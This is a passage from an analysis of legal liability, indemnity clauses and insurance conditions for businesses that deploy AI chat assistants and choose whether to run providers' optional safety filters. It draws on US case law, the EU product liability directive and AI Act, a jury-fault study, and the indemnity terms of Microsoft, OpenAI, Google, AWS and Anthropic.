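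The lower courts had held that a manufacturer could not use the *Scarangella* defence when it sold to a rental company, because a rental company does not control how its customers use the machine. DiFiore and the majority disagreed and ordered a new trial. They reasoned that a rental company can know its customers, question them about the job and refuse to rent to them, so its lack of direct control is relevant but not decisive. Rivera argued in dissent that the renter was best placed to weigh the risk, and that nobody had shown he knew about the door.

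### An optional AI filter under the New York test

Suppose the customer who mixed the cleaning products sues the provider, and the retailer had not been running an available filter.

The provider must first show that the retailer knew about the filter, and the default setting greatly affects how hard that is. A retailer that switched the filter off clearly knew it existed. But if the filter was off by default and the retailer's engineer never opened that part of the documentation, the provider is in the same position as the sellers of the truck. Amazon, whose filters are all optional, therefore seems to need better evidence of what its customers knew than Microsoft, whose filters are on by default. A provider could get that evidence by making customers confirm their choice when they set up the service.

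The second condition is easy to meet. A language model that sorts a company's invoices is not unreasonably dangerous without a self-harm filter, and providers sell the same model for thousands of such uses.

The third condition is harder to judge. The retailer knows its own products and customers better than the provider can, which is the strongest argument for leaving the decision to the retailer.

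But Clifford knew what alarms and horns do, while a retailer choosing a filter may not know how many harmful answers it will miss or how many harmless questions it will block. Published error rates are measured on other people's test questions. The retailer could test a filter on its own customers' questions, but a provider serving thousands of businesses sees far more attacks and failures than any one of them.

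The product can also change after the decision. The bus Thomas Built delivered was still the same bus on the day of the accident, but an AI provider may update the model or retrain the filter while the retailer's settings stay as they were. A well-considered decision in March could therefore apply to a rather different product by September. *Robinson* fits badly for the same reason, since its test applies to a product as it leaves the manufacturer's hands, and a rented model stays on the provider's computers.

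The people at risk are also different. Huntington supervised its drivers, and the rental company's staff could ask each renter what the machine was for, whereas anyone who opens the page can use a website assistant. After *Fasolas*, this difference would not rule out the defence, but a jury could reasonably doubt that the retailer was able to judge the risk for everyone who might use the chat.

If the provider wins on these grounds, the retailer is more exposed. Workers' compensation law protected Huntington from a direct suit by its own driver, but it would not protect the retailer from a suit by a customer. The provider would defend itself with evidence that the retailer knew about the filter and chose to go without it, and the customer could use the same evidence to show that the retailer was negligent. The retailer would then need a reason as good as Clifford's, and preferably a substitute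 precaution that worked better than the horn.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces the European Union's 1985 law and sets much clearer rules for software. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, even if they were not at fault.

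Under the directive, software now counts as a product whether it is installed on a device or runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It still covers a free chat window on a shop's website, because it applies to products that a business supplies free of charge.

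A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, according to the European Parliament's summary. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases.

Under the directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, which for a rented model means as long as the service runs. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, explains that during that time the manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a needed security update. A provider that weakened its filter in an update could not defend itself by showing that the original version was safe.

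The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination, so it would not cover Jake Moffatt's lost airfare or a refund that the retailer's assistant promised by mistake. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), businesses that sell an AI agent under their own brand are liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

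The directive may not cover an injury caused by bad advice. Its definition of a product excludes information, including the content of digital files such as e-books. The retailer could argue that a wrong answer about cleaning products is only information. The customer could reply that the answer had no author and was produced by running software, which under the directive can cause damage "through its execution". The courts will have to decide between these arguments, and much of the directive's effect on chatbots depends on their decision.

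If the answer does count as a defect in a product, the customer may be able to sue two companies. A business that puts its own name on a product can be liable as its manufacturer, which may apply to the retailer because customers see only its name. The provider can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either. In Januschewsky's view, a business does not become a manufacturer by using AI only internally.

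Article 15 of the directive prevents companies from using a contract to limit or exclude what they owe the injured person. In the earlier example, a customer wins $200,000 from a retailer whose contract caps the provider's liability at $30,000. If the model was defective, she could instead claim the whole $200,000 from the provider. The cap would not reduce her claim, but it would still affect how the two companies divided the bill afterwards. Indemnities between companies remain valid, and a business customer can even agree not to seek repayment from a very small software supplier.

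A company also becomes a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Product safety law may define which changes are substantial. If it does not, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

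Switching off a filter probably isn't a substantial change, even though it may well increase the risk, because a provider that built the switch has presumably foreseen that customers will use it. A company that retrained a downloaded model to remove its refusals and then sold it would be much more likely to have made a substantial change. Januschewsky similarly expects a business to be liable as a manufacturer if it rebuilds an open-source program and sells it as its own.

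EU countries must pass national laws to put the directive into effect, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline. Germany's parliament adopted its law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27. Austria is late. Public consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on November 12, but by December 4 the government had not sent a bill to parliament. A directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company without a national law, so an Austrian victim may have to rely at first on the country's 1988 act. Januschewsky still advises businesses to prepare as though the new rules already applied, since Austria has little freedom to change their content.

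Other national laws govern losses that the directive doesn't cover. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. EU lawmakers are split over whether to propose a new one, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

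### When switching off a filter could make a deployer the provider

The EU's AI Act is a safety law and does not itself compensate victims, but it can change a deployer's legal role. The Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Under Article 25, another company takes over those duties in three situations:

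- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The new provider must then manage the system's risks, prepare technical documentation and have the system assessed before use. The original provider normally has to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

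Switching off the filter on an ordinary AI shop assistant would not trigger Article 25, because the assistant is not high-risk. The retailer would be far more likely to trigger it by using the same model to rank job applicants, even with every filter on.

When a business removes a safety feature from a system that is already high-risk, whether it becomes the provider depends on what the original provider assessed. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a recruitment tool passed its assessment with a mandatory human approval step, and an employer found a way to remove that step, the employer could well become the provider. The same change would not be substantial if the provider had assessed the tool with and without the step and let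 customers choose.

This gives providers some influence over who has the duties. A provider that documents a setting as optional stays responsible for the system when a customer uses that setting, but one that tells customers never to switch the feature off can argue more strongly that a customer who does so has taken over responsibility. This may also affect product liability, because the new directive treats a provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer.

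### How juries and statutes divide the blame

The juries in the New York cases divided fault by percentage, and states differ widely in how those percentages determine what each defendant owes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and another 98%. If each defendant pays only its own share, the first owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from either defendant, so the first may have to pay all of it if the second has no money.

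Most rules reduce a victim's award by the victim's share of the fault, but under contributory negligence a victim with any fault receives nothing. Many states use thresholds between these extremes. Some bar a victim who is 50% at fault from recovering anything, and some make a defendant liable for all the damages once its share of the fault reaches 51%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people change their findings of fault when they learn about these thresholds, and who gets the blame when people want to blame the AI. They recruited 199 US participants online. Each judged two of four invented accidents involving a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data.

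In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person or business using it, and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided fault again among the other three. Before a third round, some learned about a rule with a threshold and others only about rules without one. A calculator converted their percentages into dollars for them.

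Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both accidents, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI. They did so more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm in the story. About 40% of responses blamed the AI for the leaked manuscript, compared with about 10% for the weight-loss plan.

When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often did not transfer its share to the deployer. Three people gave the same first answer about the manuscript, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then gave the deployer all of the AI's 15%. Another spread it roughly in proportion to the existing shares. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25%. The third person's change would cost the victim $15,000 on a $100,000 injury if the award falls by the victim's share.

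The researchers call this blame leakage. It occurred in 71 of 97 responses (73%) when measured against a standard in which the deployer absorbs all of the AI's blame, and in 26 of 95 (27%) when measured against a proportional split. The rate therefore depends heavily on who ought to answer for an AI system, which the experiment could not determine.

The thresholds had little effect. Participants rarely moved their findings across a threshold, and those who did mentioned neither the rule nor the money when explaining why. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that states could apply joint and several liability to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims would lose less compensation when blame shifts to others. A retailer found 10% at fault for a $2 million injury might then owe nearly all of it, instead of $200,000, and would have a much stronger reason to make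 sure it could show that it took care.

The participants answered alone, while real jurors deliberate. The experiment also varied the legal rules but not the safety settings, so it cannot show how much credit jurors would give a deployer for keeping a filter on. In *Hoover*, Judge Smith complained in dissent that American juries assign fault to whoever can afford to pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that did not support this simple explanation. Jurors in that research held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, which would also lead them to assign companies more fault.

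Colorado's 2026 statute, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides fault in discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Under section 6-1-1707, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers and deployers share fault according to how much each contributed. An employer that ignored the developer's instructions for testing a hiring tool might therefore bear more of the fault than one that followed them.

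A law that divides fault between a developer and a deployer may still let one agree to repay the other. A developer that is 70% at fault could have a contract that makes the deployer cover that 70%, unless the law voids such agreements. A deployer with an indemnity for discrimination claims would have to check whether the law voids it before relying on it.

### Safe harbours and proposed laws

Some laws protect companies that follow a recognised standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids certain intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

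The Texas defence protects a company from state penalties but not from a customer's lawsuit, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. A framework of this kind describes how a company should manage risk in general, so the retailer could follow it carefully and still leave a particular filter off for documented reasons.

The proposed federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI tools to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update documents explaining how its model works and where it fails. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. A doctor who relied on a faulty tool could then face the patient's claim without being able to pass it on to the developer. The bill would not change liability for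 the shop assistant, because its customers are not clients of a professional.

By contrast, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in Transformer. Developers would then have more reason to lock safety features on, because they might have to pay for harm that followed when a customer switched the features off.

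## What AI providers' indemnity clauses require

Most large AI providers promise to pay if someone sues a business customer because a model's output copied protected work. Microsoft made this offer in September 2023, after customers raised concerns about copyright. It said it would defend businesses sued over the output of its Copilot assistants and pay any judgment or settlement, provided they had used the product's built-in guardrails (Lucariello, *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment*, 2023). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that because the company was charging businesses for the assistants, "we should make this our problem" if their use created legal issues (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft announces Copilot Copyright Commitment*, 2023).

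Microsoft later extended the promise to Azure OpenAI, the service businesses use to build their own products on OpenAI's models. Mondaq's *anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise ai customers* names IBM and Google among the providers that made similar offers before Anthropic did. Anthropic's terms took effect on January 1, 2024, according to the announcement quoted by Durner in *Anthropic Indemnification*.

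Smith's reason explains why a provider would cover its customers, but not why it would attach conditions. The conditions make more sense given who controls the product. Microsoft asks for no extra steps from customers whose assistants have fixed safety systems. But a business that builds its own assistant can rewrite the instructions and loosen the filters, so under an unconditional promise Microsoft would pay for lawsuits that the customer's choices had made more likely. A more sceptical explanation is that conditions let a provider advertise a broad promise and seldom have to keep it. The wording matters a great deal, and it varies between providers.

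The table compares Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and the service terms of Google Cloud and AWS. GitHub, the software platform that Microsoft owns, has its own row because Microsoft sets a separate condition for it.

| Provider | Claims the promise covers | Features the customer must use | Who must show compliance | Some other exclusions |
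|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, configurable services | Intellectual property claims over output | An instruction against infringement and a test report; for some uses, also a copied-material check and jailbreak detection | The customer | Deliberate infringement, trademarks |
| GitHub | Intellectual property claims over output | Blocking of matching code, or compliance with the licences cited | The customer | Deliberate infringement, trademarks |
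| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims over output | Any "relevant" citation, filtering or safety feature | Not stated in the clause | Modified output, output combined with other companies' products, trademarks |
| Google Cloud | Intellectual property claims over unmodified output; separately, over training data | Citations, filters, instructions and other tools for responsible use | Not stated in the clause | Use after a rights holder complains, trademarks |
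| AWS | Intellectual property claims over output from listed services | "Available filters and other tools" | The customer must supply records | Breach of the agreement, use after notice to stop, trademarks |
| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims over paid use, output and training data | None named | Not stated in the clause | Claims arising from modifications, combinations, inputs or breach of the agreement; trademarks |

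A customer also loses cover from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic if it knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing. The trademark exclusion can apply even when the customer acted honestly. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a business that uses Copilot to design an original logo that happens to resemble somebody else's. Microsoft's promise would not cover a trademark claim over that logo.

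AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI (in its May 2025 services agreement) exempt their indemnity for copyright claims from their usual liability caps. When the indemnity applies, a retailer that pays one of these providers $30,000 a year could therefore receive far more than $30,000 towards a claim.

### Microsoft's list

Microsoft gives the most exact requirements. Every business that builds on Azure OpenAI must include a standing instruction that tells the model to avoid copyright infringement, for which Microsoft supplies sample wording. The business must also test its own product for copied material, either by having people try to provoke copying or by measuring the output systematically. It doesn't have to test Microsoft's underlying service. It must fix any "significant ongoing reproduction" it finds, keep the test report and hand it over if there is a claim.

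Further requirements depend on what the product is for:

- A product for open-ended writing must run the copied-text check and the jailbreak detector, both in blocking mode.
- A product that generates code must run the jailbreak detector in blocking mode and the copied-code check in either of two modes. It can block matching code, or it can label the match and let it through, in which case the business must comply with any licence cited for the code in dispute.
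- Image generation, speech transcription and all other uses have no additional requirements.

GitHub customers have the same choice between blocking matching code and complying with the cited licence, and Microsoft requires no other safeguards from them.

The choice between labelling and blocking matching code makes the indemnity condition easier to meet. A software company that often needs common open-source code can keep the labels and follow the licences, while a company that doesn't want to check licences can block the matches. Under both options, the customer has to deal with the copying that the feature detects.

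Microsoft's indemnity still covers a business that uses an asynchronous filter, which lets text reach the reader before the check has finished. If the filter later flags text as protected, the indemnity does not cover that text, unless it is code and the business complies with the cited licence. The business therefore loses cover only for text that the filter would have caught before it reached the reader if the check had finished first.

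The list leaves out several features that matter to a shop assistant, including the detector for indirect attacks and the grounding check. The retailer could leave both off and still meet every item on the list.

Microsoft's contract also contains broader conditions. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (August 2026), an analysis by a licensing consultancy, describes a general duty to use the product's built-in filtering and safety systems and leave them in place. A retailer that followed the list exactly but weakened its violence filter might still face a dispute over its indemnity.

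The list itself is also ambiguous. The filters for written output apply to "journalistic content, writing assistance, or other open text generation scenarios". It is unclear whether that includes an assistant that answers questions about orders and returns. If it does, the retailer needs two filters in blocking mode; otherwise it needs only the instruction and the report. The cautious choice is to run both filters, since their fees are small compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

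### Broader wording at OpenAI, Google and Amazon

OpenAI withdraws its indemnity if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. "Did not use" covers features that the customer never found.

If "relevant" means relevant to the claim, a missing self-harm filter should not affect a dispute over copied text, but if it means relevant to the customer's product, the retailer could lose its copyright cover because that filter was missing. The first reading seems more natural in a clause about intellectual property, but the clause also lists "safety features" separately from citations and filters, which may support the second.

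Read literally, the reference to users could also make a retailer lose its cover if a shopper copies text from the assistant and ignores the source citation that came with it, even if the retailer had every feature on. An attack detector might help a little by stopping shoppers who deliberately try to extract copied text, but no setting can ensure that shoppers read citations.

OpenAI also excludes output used "in combination with products or services not provided by or on behalf of OpenAI". Read literally, this exclusion would apply to every answer a retailer displays on its own website next to its catalogue. OpenAI presumably did not mean to exclude every customer application, since it offers this indemnity specifically to customers who build applications. But a retailer could not be certain how far the exclusion reached until someone disputed a claim.

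Under section 20 of Google's terms for AI services, Google Cloud's indemnity does not cover output if the customer "disregards, disables, modifies, or circumvents" source citations, filters, instructions or other tools for using the output responsibly. The wording is not limited to copyright tools, so it could include a harassment filter. The exclusion also applies when Google changes the tool at the customer's request.

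Google doesn't apply this condition to its separate indemnity for claims that it infringed copyright by training its models on protected works. A customer that switched off a filter would keep this protection, which makes sense because the customer's settings don't affect how Google trained the model. But this indemnity doesn't cover claims about a particular piece of output.

AWS's indemnity excludes customers who "interfere with or fail to enable available filters and other tools". The filters are optional, so a retailer that keeps the default settings may already be excluded.

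It is also unclear how many filters the retailer would need. For the shop in the earlier examples, the filters for harmful text and forbidden topics cost nearly $8,000 a year, and a grounding check against a short returns policy adds about $4,400. If "available filters" means all three, the shop would pay about $12,300 a year. None of them is built mainly to detect copied text, so for copyright they resemble the useless filter in the earlier example, which was worth $9,000 a year for the cover alone. Because the three filters cost more than that, a retailer that cared only about the copyright cover would run none of them. It could argue that a separately billed filter is not part of the model it rented, but it would be making that argument after being sued.

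Anthropic's indemnity clause does not make cover conditional on using a filter. It excludes claims to the extent that they arise from a breach of the agreement, which incorporates Anthropic's usage policy and its terms for particular services. It also excludes claims that arise from using output in a way the customer should have known was infringing. These exclusions give customers some reason to be careful. But a retailer would gain much less from adding a copied-text check than it would if cover depended on having one, because the indemnity pays for most of the loss either way.

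A broad clause lets a provider release a better detector and expect customers to use it, without having to rewrite the contract. A fixed list can become outdated. For example, Microsoft still requires a copied-code check whose index ends in April 2023. Lists also encourage customers to comply in form only, though that is harder to do with Microsoft's requirement to test the product and fix the problems found.

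An exact list is probably better than a broad clause at changing a deployer's settings, though. An engineer can compare a configuration with Microsoft's list in an afternoon. With a broad clause, a cautious retailer may run filters it doesn't need, and a sceptical one may decide that the provider will find a reason to refuse anyway. Vague wording also lowers a retailer's estimate of how often cover would pay, and the retailer in the earlier example ran the $8,000 filter only if it thought cover would pay more than half the time.

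### A copyright claim, first with every setting right

Suppose the retailer builds its assistant on Azure OpenAI. A shopper asks which vacuum cleaner is best for pet hair, and the assistant replies with most of a newspaper's review. Microsoft's copied-text check covers news, but it misses this article. The newspaper sues, and the case ends in a $300,000 settlement after $150,000 of legal work.

In the first version, the retailer did everything on the list. It instructed the model not to infringe copyright. Before launch, its staff tried to make the assistant reproduce articles, song lyrics and product descriptions. They fixed the problems they found and saved the report. The retailer ran the copied-text check and the jailbreak detector in blocking mode.

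The retailer sends Microsoft the claim, the test report and evidence of its settings. Although the filter failed to stop the copying, Microsoft defends the case and pays the settlement. The retailer avoids the $450,000 bill, though it may lose some staff time and perhaps some goodwill.

The same should be true if the check was down when the shopper asked the question. Microsoft lets requests through unfiltered when its filtering system fails, and its list requires the retailer to have the check "configured on". A retailer that had done so could argue strongly that it met the condition. The answer would be less clear under OpenAI's wording, "did not use".

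### The same claim with one setting wrong

The second version differs only in the jailbreak detector's setting. The detector had been blocking shoppers who typed things like "forget what I said before and show me the blue one", so an engineer set it to record suspected attacks but let the messages through. Nobody told the legal department about the change, and sales recovered.

The shopper who asked about vacuum cleaners was not attacking the assistant, so the detector would have let the question through in either mode. But Microsoft requires blocking mode for open-ended writing, and the customer must show that it met every relevant requirement. Microsoft could therefore refuse the claim and leave the retailer to pay the full $450,000.

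The retailer's best reply would be that its assistant is not an open-ended writing product, so it never needed the detector. Microsoft could answer that an assistant that writes product comparisons on request is an open-ended writing product. Who pays the bill could depend on how two or three words in a table of requirements are interpreted.

The same mistake could have different results with other providers. The retailer would seem to lose cover under Google's terms because it disabled or modified a tool for responsible use while producing the disputed answer. Amazon could say that the retailer interfered with an available filter. OpenAI and the retailer would argue about whether a jailbreak detector was relevant to a claim about copying. Anthropic's clause has no such condition, so the setting alone probably wouldn't affect cover.

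The retailer also has to act quickly once the newspaper complains. Google excludes output that the customer uses after a rights holder gives notice of an infringement claim, and Amazon excludes claims that arise after the customer receives notice to stop using the output. Deleting one saved answer may not be enough, because the assistant writes a new answer for each shopper and could reproduce the same review unless the retailer blocks that text.

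### Whether the missing feature has to have caused the claim

In the second version, the retailer loses $450,000 because it was missing a detector that had nothing to do with the copying. Could it recover the money by proving that the missing detector made no difference?

As worded, most of the clauses do not require a causal link between a missing safeguard and the disputed output. Microsoft's clause depends on whether the product that delivered the output had the required safeguards. Google Cloud's exclusion applies to the particular output in dispute, so a filter that the retailer disabled in June should not affect coverage for an answer from May. But the exclusion does not depend on whether the filter would have stopped the disputed output.

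AWS's terms are the clearest evidence that the omission is deliberate. They exclude claims over a customised model only if the infringement would not have happened "but for" the customisation. The filter exclusion, two items earlier in the same sentence, has no such test. A court could reasonably conclude that Amazon knew how to require a causal link and chose not to. OpenAI's 2025 agreement supports a similar inference. Its general indemnity for the service applies a "but for" test to the customer's application, but its output indemnity applies no such test to unused features.

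Anthropic's indemnity exclusions apply only "to the extent" that a claim arises from the listed cause. If a retailer edited one paragraph of an answer and a newspaper sued over another, the indemnity should still cover the claim.

A retailer facing one of the stricter clauses would still have two arguments for coverage. American courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the company that drafted it, which could help with a word such as "relevant". They can also excuse a failure to meet a condition if losing the benefit would be badly out of proportion to the failure, unless the condition was a material part of the bargain. A provider would argue that the safety settings were material. Neither argument looks strong enough for the retailer to rely on when choosing its settings.

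Requiring a causal link would change a business's incentive to switch on a filter, as well as the outcome of a dispute. In the earlier example, the retailer expected to lose $10,000 a year to lawsuits with the filter off and $4,000 with it on, and cover paid nine times in ten. Suppose a missing filter removed cover only for the lawsuits that the filter would have prevented. With the filter off, the retailer would bear all $6,000 of those losses plus a tenth of the other $4,000, for a total of $6,400. With the filter on, it would bear $400, so the filter would save it $6,000 a year, the full loss that the filter prevents.

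| Effect of leaving the filter off | Yearly gain from a working filter | Yearly gain from a useless filter |
|---|---|---|
| All cover lost | $9,600 | $9,000 |
| Cover lost only for lawsuits the filter would have prevented | $6,000 | $0 |

The second rule gives the right incentive by Shavell's test if the lawsuits reflect all the harm. The retailer would no longer pay for a useless filter to keep its indemnity, and it would have a reason to find out whether the filter worked. But it would leave the $8,000 filter off, because the gain is only $6,000. A provider that wants customers to run its filters therefore has good reason to leave out the causal link.

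Proving that a filter would have blocked a disputed answer would be difficult, though perhaps less so than proving that most other safety devices would have worked. No one can repeat a factory accident with the guard in place, but an expert can run a saved answer through a filter and see whether the filter blocks it. This works only if the answer was logged and the provider can supply the version of the filter that was running at the time. The test would also be harder to run for a jailbreak detector if the dispute concerned a long conversation rather than a single message.

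Disputes over these questions may not produce public rulings. OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Anthropic's terms require arbitration for most customer disputes, and arbitration is usually private. If a provider refused to pay because a filter was off and an arbitrator agreed, other customers might never learn how the arbitrator had interpreted the clause.

A provider could also choose to pay when it doesn't have to. Providers offer indemnities partly to win customers, and refusing to cover a large customer over a setting irrelevant to the claim would be bad publicity. A small retailer has less reason to expect the same treatment.

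### Conditions that change after the retailer signs

A retailer that meets every condition in January can miss one by December without changing its settings, because Microsoft can add requirements. Microsoft generally gives customers six months to adopt a new requirement for an existing service, but requirements for a new service, feature, model or use can apply from launch. An engineer who moves the assistant to a new model should therefore check the requirements again that day.

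SAMexpert points out that Microsoft keeps this list of requirements on a separate page, so it can change while the main contract stays the same. A customer with a claim may need to find both the contract and the version of the list that applied when its assistant produced the output.

In August 2026, Microsoft also reworded the condition so that it applies to every product covered by the commitment that has configurable instructions or safety systems. According to SAMexpert, customers must meet the published requirements even if they leave the default settings unchanged. The retailer can't assume that the defaults meet Microsoft's conditions, partly because no default setting can supply the test report.

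SAMexpert's June edition reports that Microsoft deleted a contract statement that its indemnity covered Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants, and didn't mention the deletion in its summary of changes. SAMexpert found that the indemnity still applied because the separate page of requirements still included Copilot Studio. A lawyer who read only the contract could have concluded that Copilot Studio was no longer covered.

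According to the same SAMexpert page, Microsoft covers the output of an outside model that a customer connects to Copilot Studio only if the customer runs the model through Azure OpenAI and follows the list for that service. Microsoft has since changed its terms for AI output again, and its *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a clarification dated November 15.

OpenAI protects its customers better against such changes. Under its May 2025 services agreement, the customer gets the output indemnity as it stood when the agreement began, and OpenAI cannot materially reduce it without the customer's written consent. The retailer should save a copy of the terms on the day it signs, because the version on OpenAI's website may change later.

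Google Cloud published ten versions of its terms between January and July 2026, but the terms cover many services, so most of the edits may have had nothing to do with indemnities.

Amazon has also revised its terms several times since the May 2026 version that contains the filter wording. A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, shows that Amazon added AWS DevOps Agent and AWS Security Agent to the services its indemnity covers in August. ConductAtlas' *Generative AI indemnification exclusions* confirms that the opening words of the exclusion clause were still there on October 2. A retailer that depends on this indemnity should check whether the filter condition has changed.

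### Models outside the promise

A business's choice of model can affect its indemnity more than any filter setting. AWS's indemnity covers its own Nova and Titan models, among other services. AWS also offers models from other companies, but according to its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the seller's own terms may apply to those. Two retailers with the same AWS account type and filters could therefore have quite different protection if one chose Nova and the other a start-up's model.

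The services that Google Cloud's indemnity covers include generally available versions of its Gemini models. The indemnity does not cover open models, models that a customer uploads, free use, or features that Google has not yet fully released. OpenAI's indemnity also excludes its beta services.

These limits could discourage a retailer from switching to a less familiar model, even one that copied less or refused dangerous requests more often. Suppose an open model would halve the retailer's risk of a copyright claim but came with no indemnity. The retailer might keep the riskier model because its provider would pay most claims. The earlier example of two competing filters had the same problem.

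### Harm to users

All of these promises concern intellectual property. They would not cover the harm to the shopper who mixed two cleaning products, the passenger's loss in the *Moffatt* case, or the money the retailer lost to a trickster.

Indemnity clauses give a retailer the clearest reason to run copyright features. Microsoft's list of requirements includes the copied-text check but not the grounding check, although a retailer's AI assistant probably makes mistakes about refunds more often than it copies newspaper articles.

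Some safety features required for copyright cover can also prevent other harms. Microsoft lists the jailbreak detector because of copyright, but it can also stop a customer from talking the assistant into an unauthorised discount. If the broad clauses at Google and Amazon include filters for harmful text, a retailer might switch those filters on to keep its copyright cover. Users would benefit, although the provider would still pay nothing if a filter failed and someone got hurt.

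The terms mostly make the customer responsible for harm to users. Google Cloud makes customers "solely responsible" for using, changing or not using its safety filters. Anthropic's customers must decide whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. They must also tell their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

AI agents add risk because they can take actions such as sending messages or making purchases. OpenAI's terms of November 13, 2026 make customers responsible for what its agent features do on their behalf, including any transactions. Customers must set suitable limits, review the agent's actions and provide oversight that matches the possible consequences. AWS takes a similar approach to a preview service that lets agents make payments, and gives human approval as an example of a safeguard customers should use where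 appropriate.

Unlike the copyright conditions, these duties don't earn the customer any cover. Microsoft may pay for the next claim against a customer that keeps the copied-text check on, but neither OpenAI nor Amazon promises to cover a payment that goes wrong after an employee approved it. The cover term in the earlier formula is therefore zero, so having an employee approve every payment is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss than the employee costs.

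Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the provider. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires this for third-party claims related to the customer's application. If the injured shopper sued OpenAI over the cleaning advice and won $200,000, OpenAI could ask the retailer to reimburse it. The agreement's general liability cap does not apply to indemnities, so it would not limit that payment. The European directive generally allows companies to divide the cost between themselves in this way.

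Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must defend it against claims related to the data they supply, or to use that breaks its usage policy, its service-specific terms or certain restrictions. An ordinary wrong answer about cleaning products would not obviously fall into either category. But Anthropic's liability to the customer is generally limited to the fees from the previous 12 months, so a retailer that paid the injured shopper would probably recover little from Anthropic. The retailer or its insurer would have to cover most of a $200,000 injury claim.

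## How insurance conditions work, and what they did for cyber security

If the retailer insures itself against that $200,000 claim, its insurer has the same problem as a provider that offers an indemnity. A covered retailer has less reason to run a filter that slows its chat, and the insurer can't inspect the settings every day. The closest comparison is probably cyber insurance, which has existed since the 1990s and pays for losses from hacking and data breaches. Cyber insurers also want their customers to keep particular safety features switched on.

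### Four ways to encourage a precaution

If the insurer wants the retailer to run a content filter, it could ask about the filter on the application form. The retailer's answer is a representation, a statement the insurer relies on when it decides whether to sell the policy and what to charge. If the answer is false, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from the beginning and returning the premium. But a retailer that truthfully answers yes in January and switches the filter off in February has not made a false statement.

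A warranty closes that gap. It is the retailer's promise that something is true or will stay true, for example that the filter will run all year.

The insurer could also make the filter a condition precedent, which the retailer must meet before the insurer has to pay a claim. If the retailer fails, the insurer can decline that claim, but the policy stays in force and may cover later ones, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Even if the policy calls the term a condition precedent, a court may decide that it is only an ordinary condition. The insurer then has to pay the claim and can only seek damages from the retailer, which are rarely worth much.

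The mildest option is a discount. A retailer without the filter pays more but keeps its cover. In the earlier example, a fair discount was $5,400 a year. Some cyber insurers instead lower the deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears.

### Promises that had nothing to do with the loss

According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, English law used to require policyholders to comply with a warranty exactly, even if it made no difference to the risk. Any breach ended the insurer's liability from that moment, and correcting the breach did not restore the cover.

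Suppose the retailer had promised to keep its filter on, and an engineer switched it off for two weeks in March. Under the old rule, the retailer would have had no cover for an answer its assistant gave in June, even though the filter was running again by then. Insurers could also add a sentence that made the application form the "basis of the contract", which turned every answer on it into a warranty. A business could then lose its cover over a harmless mistake on the form.

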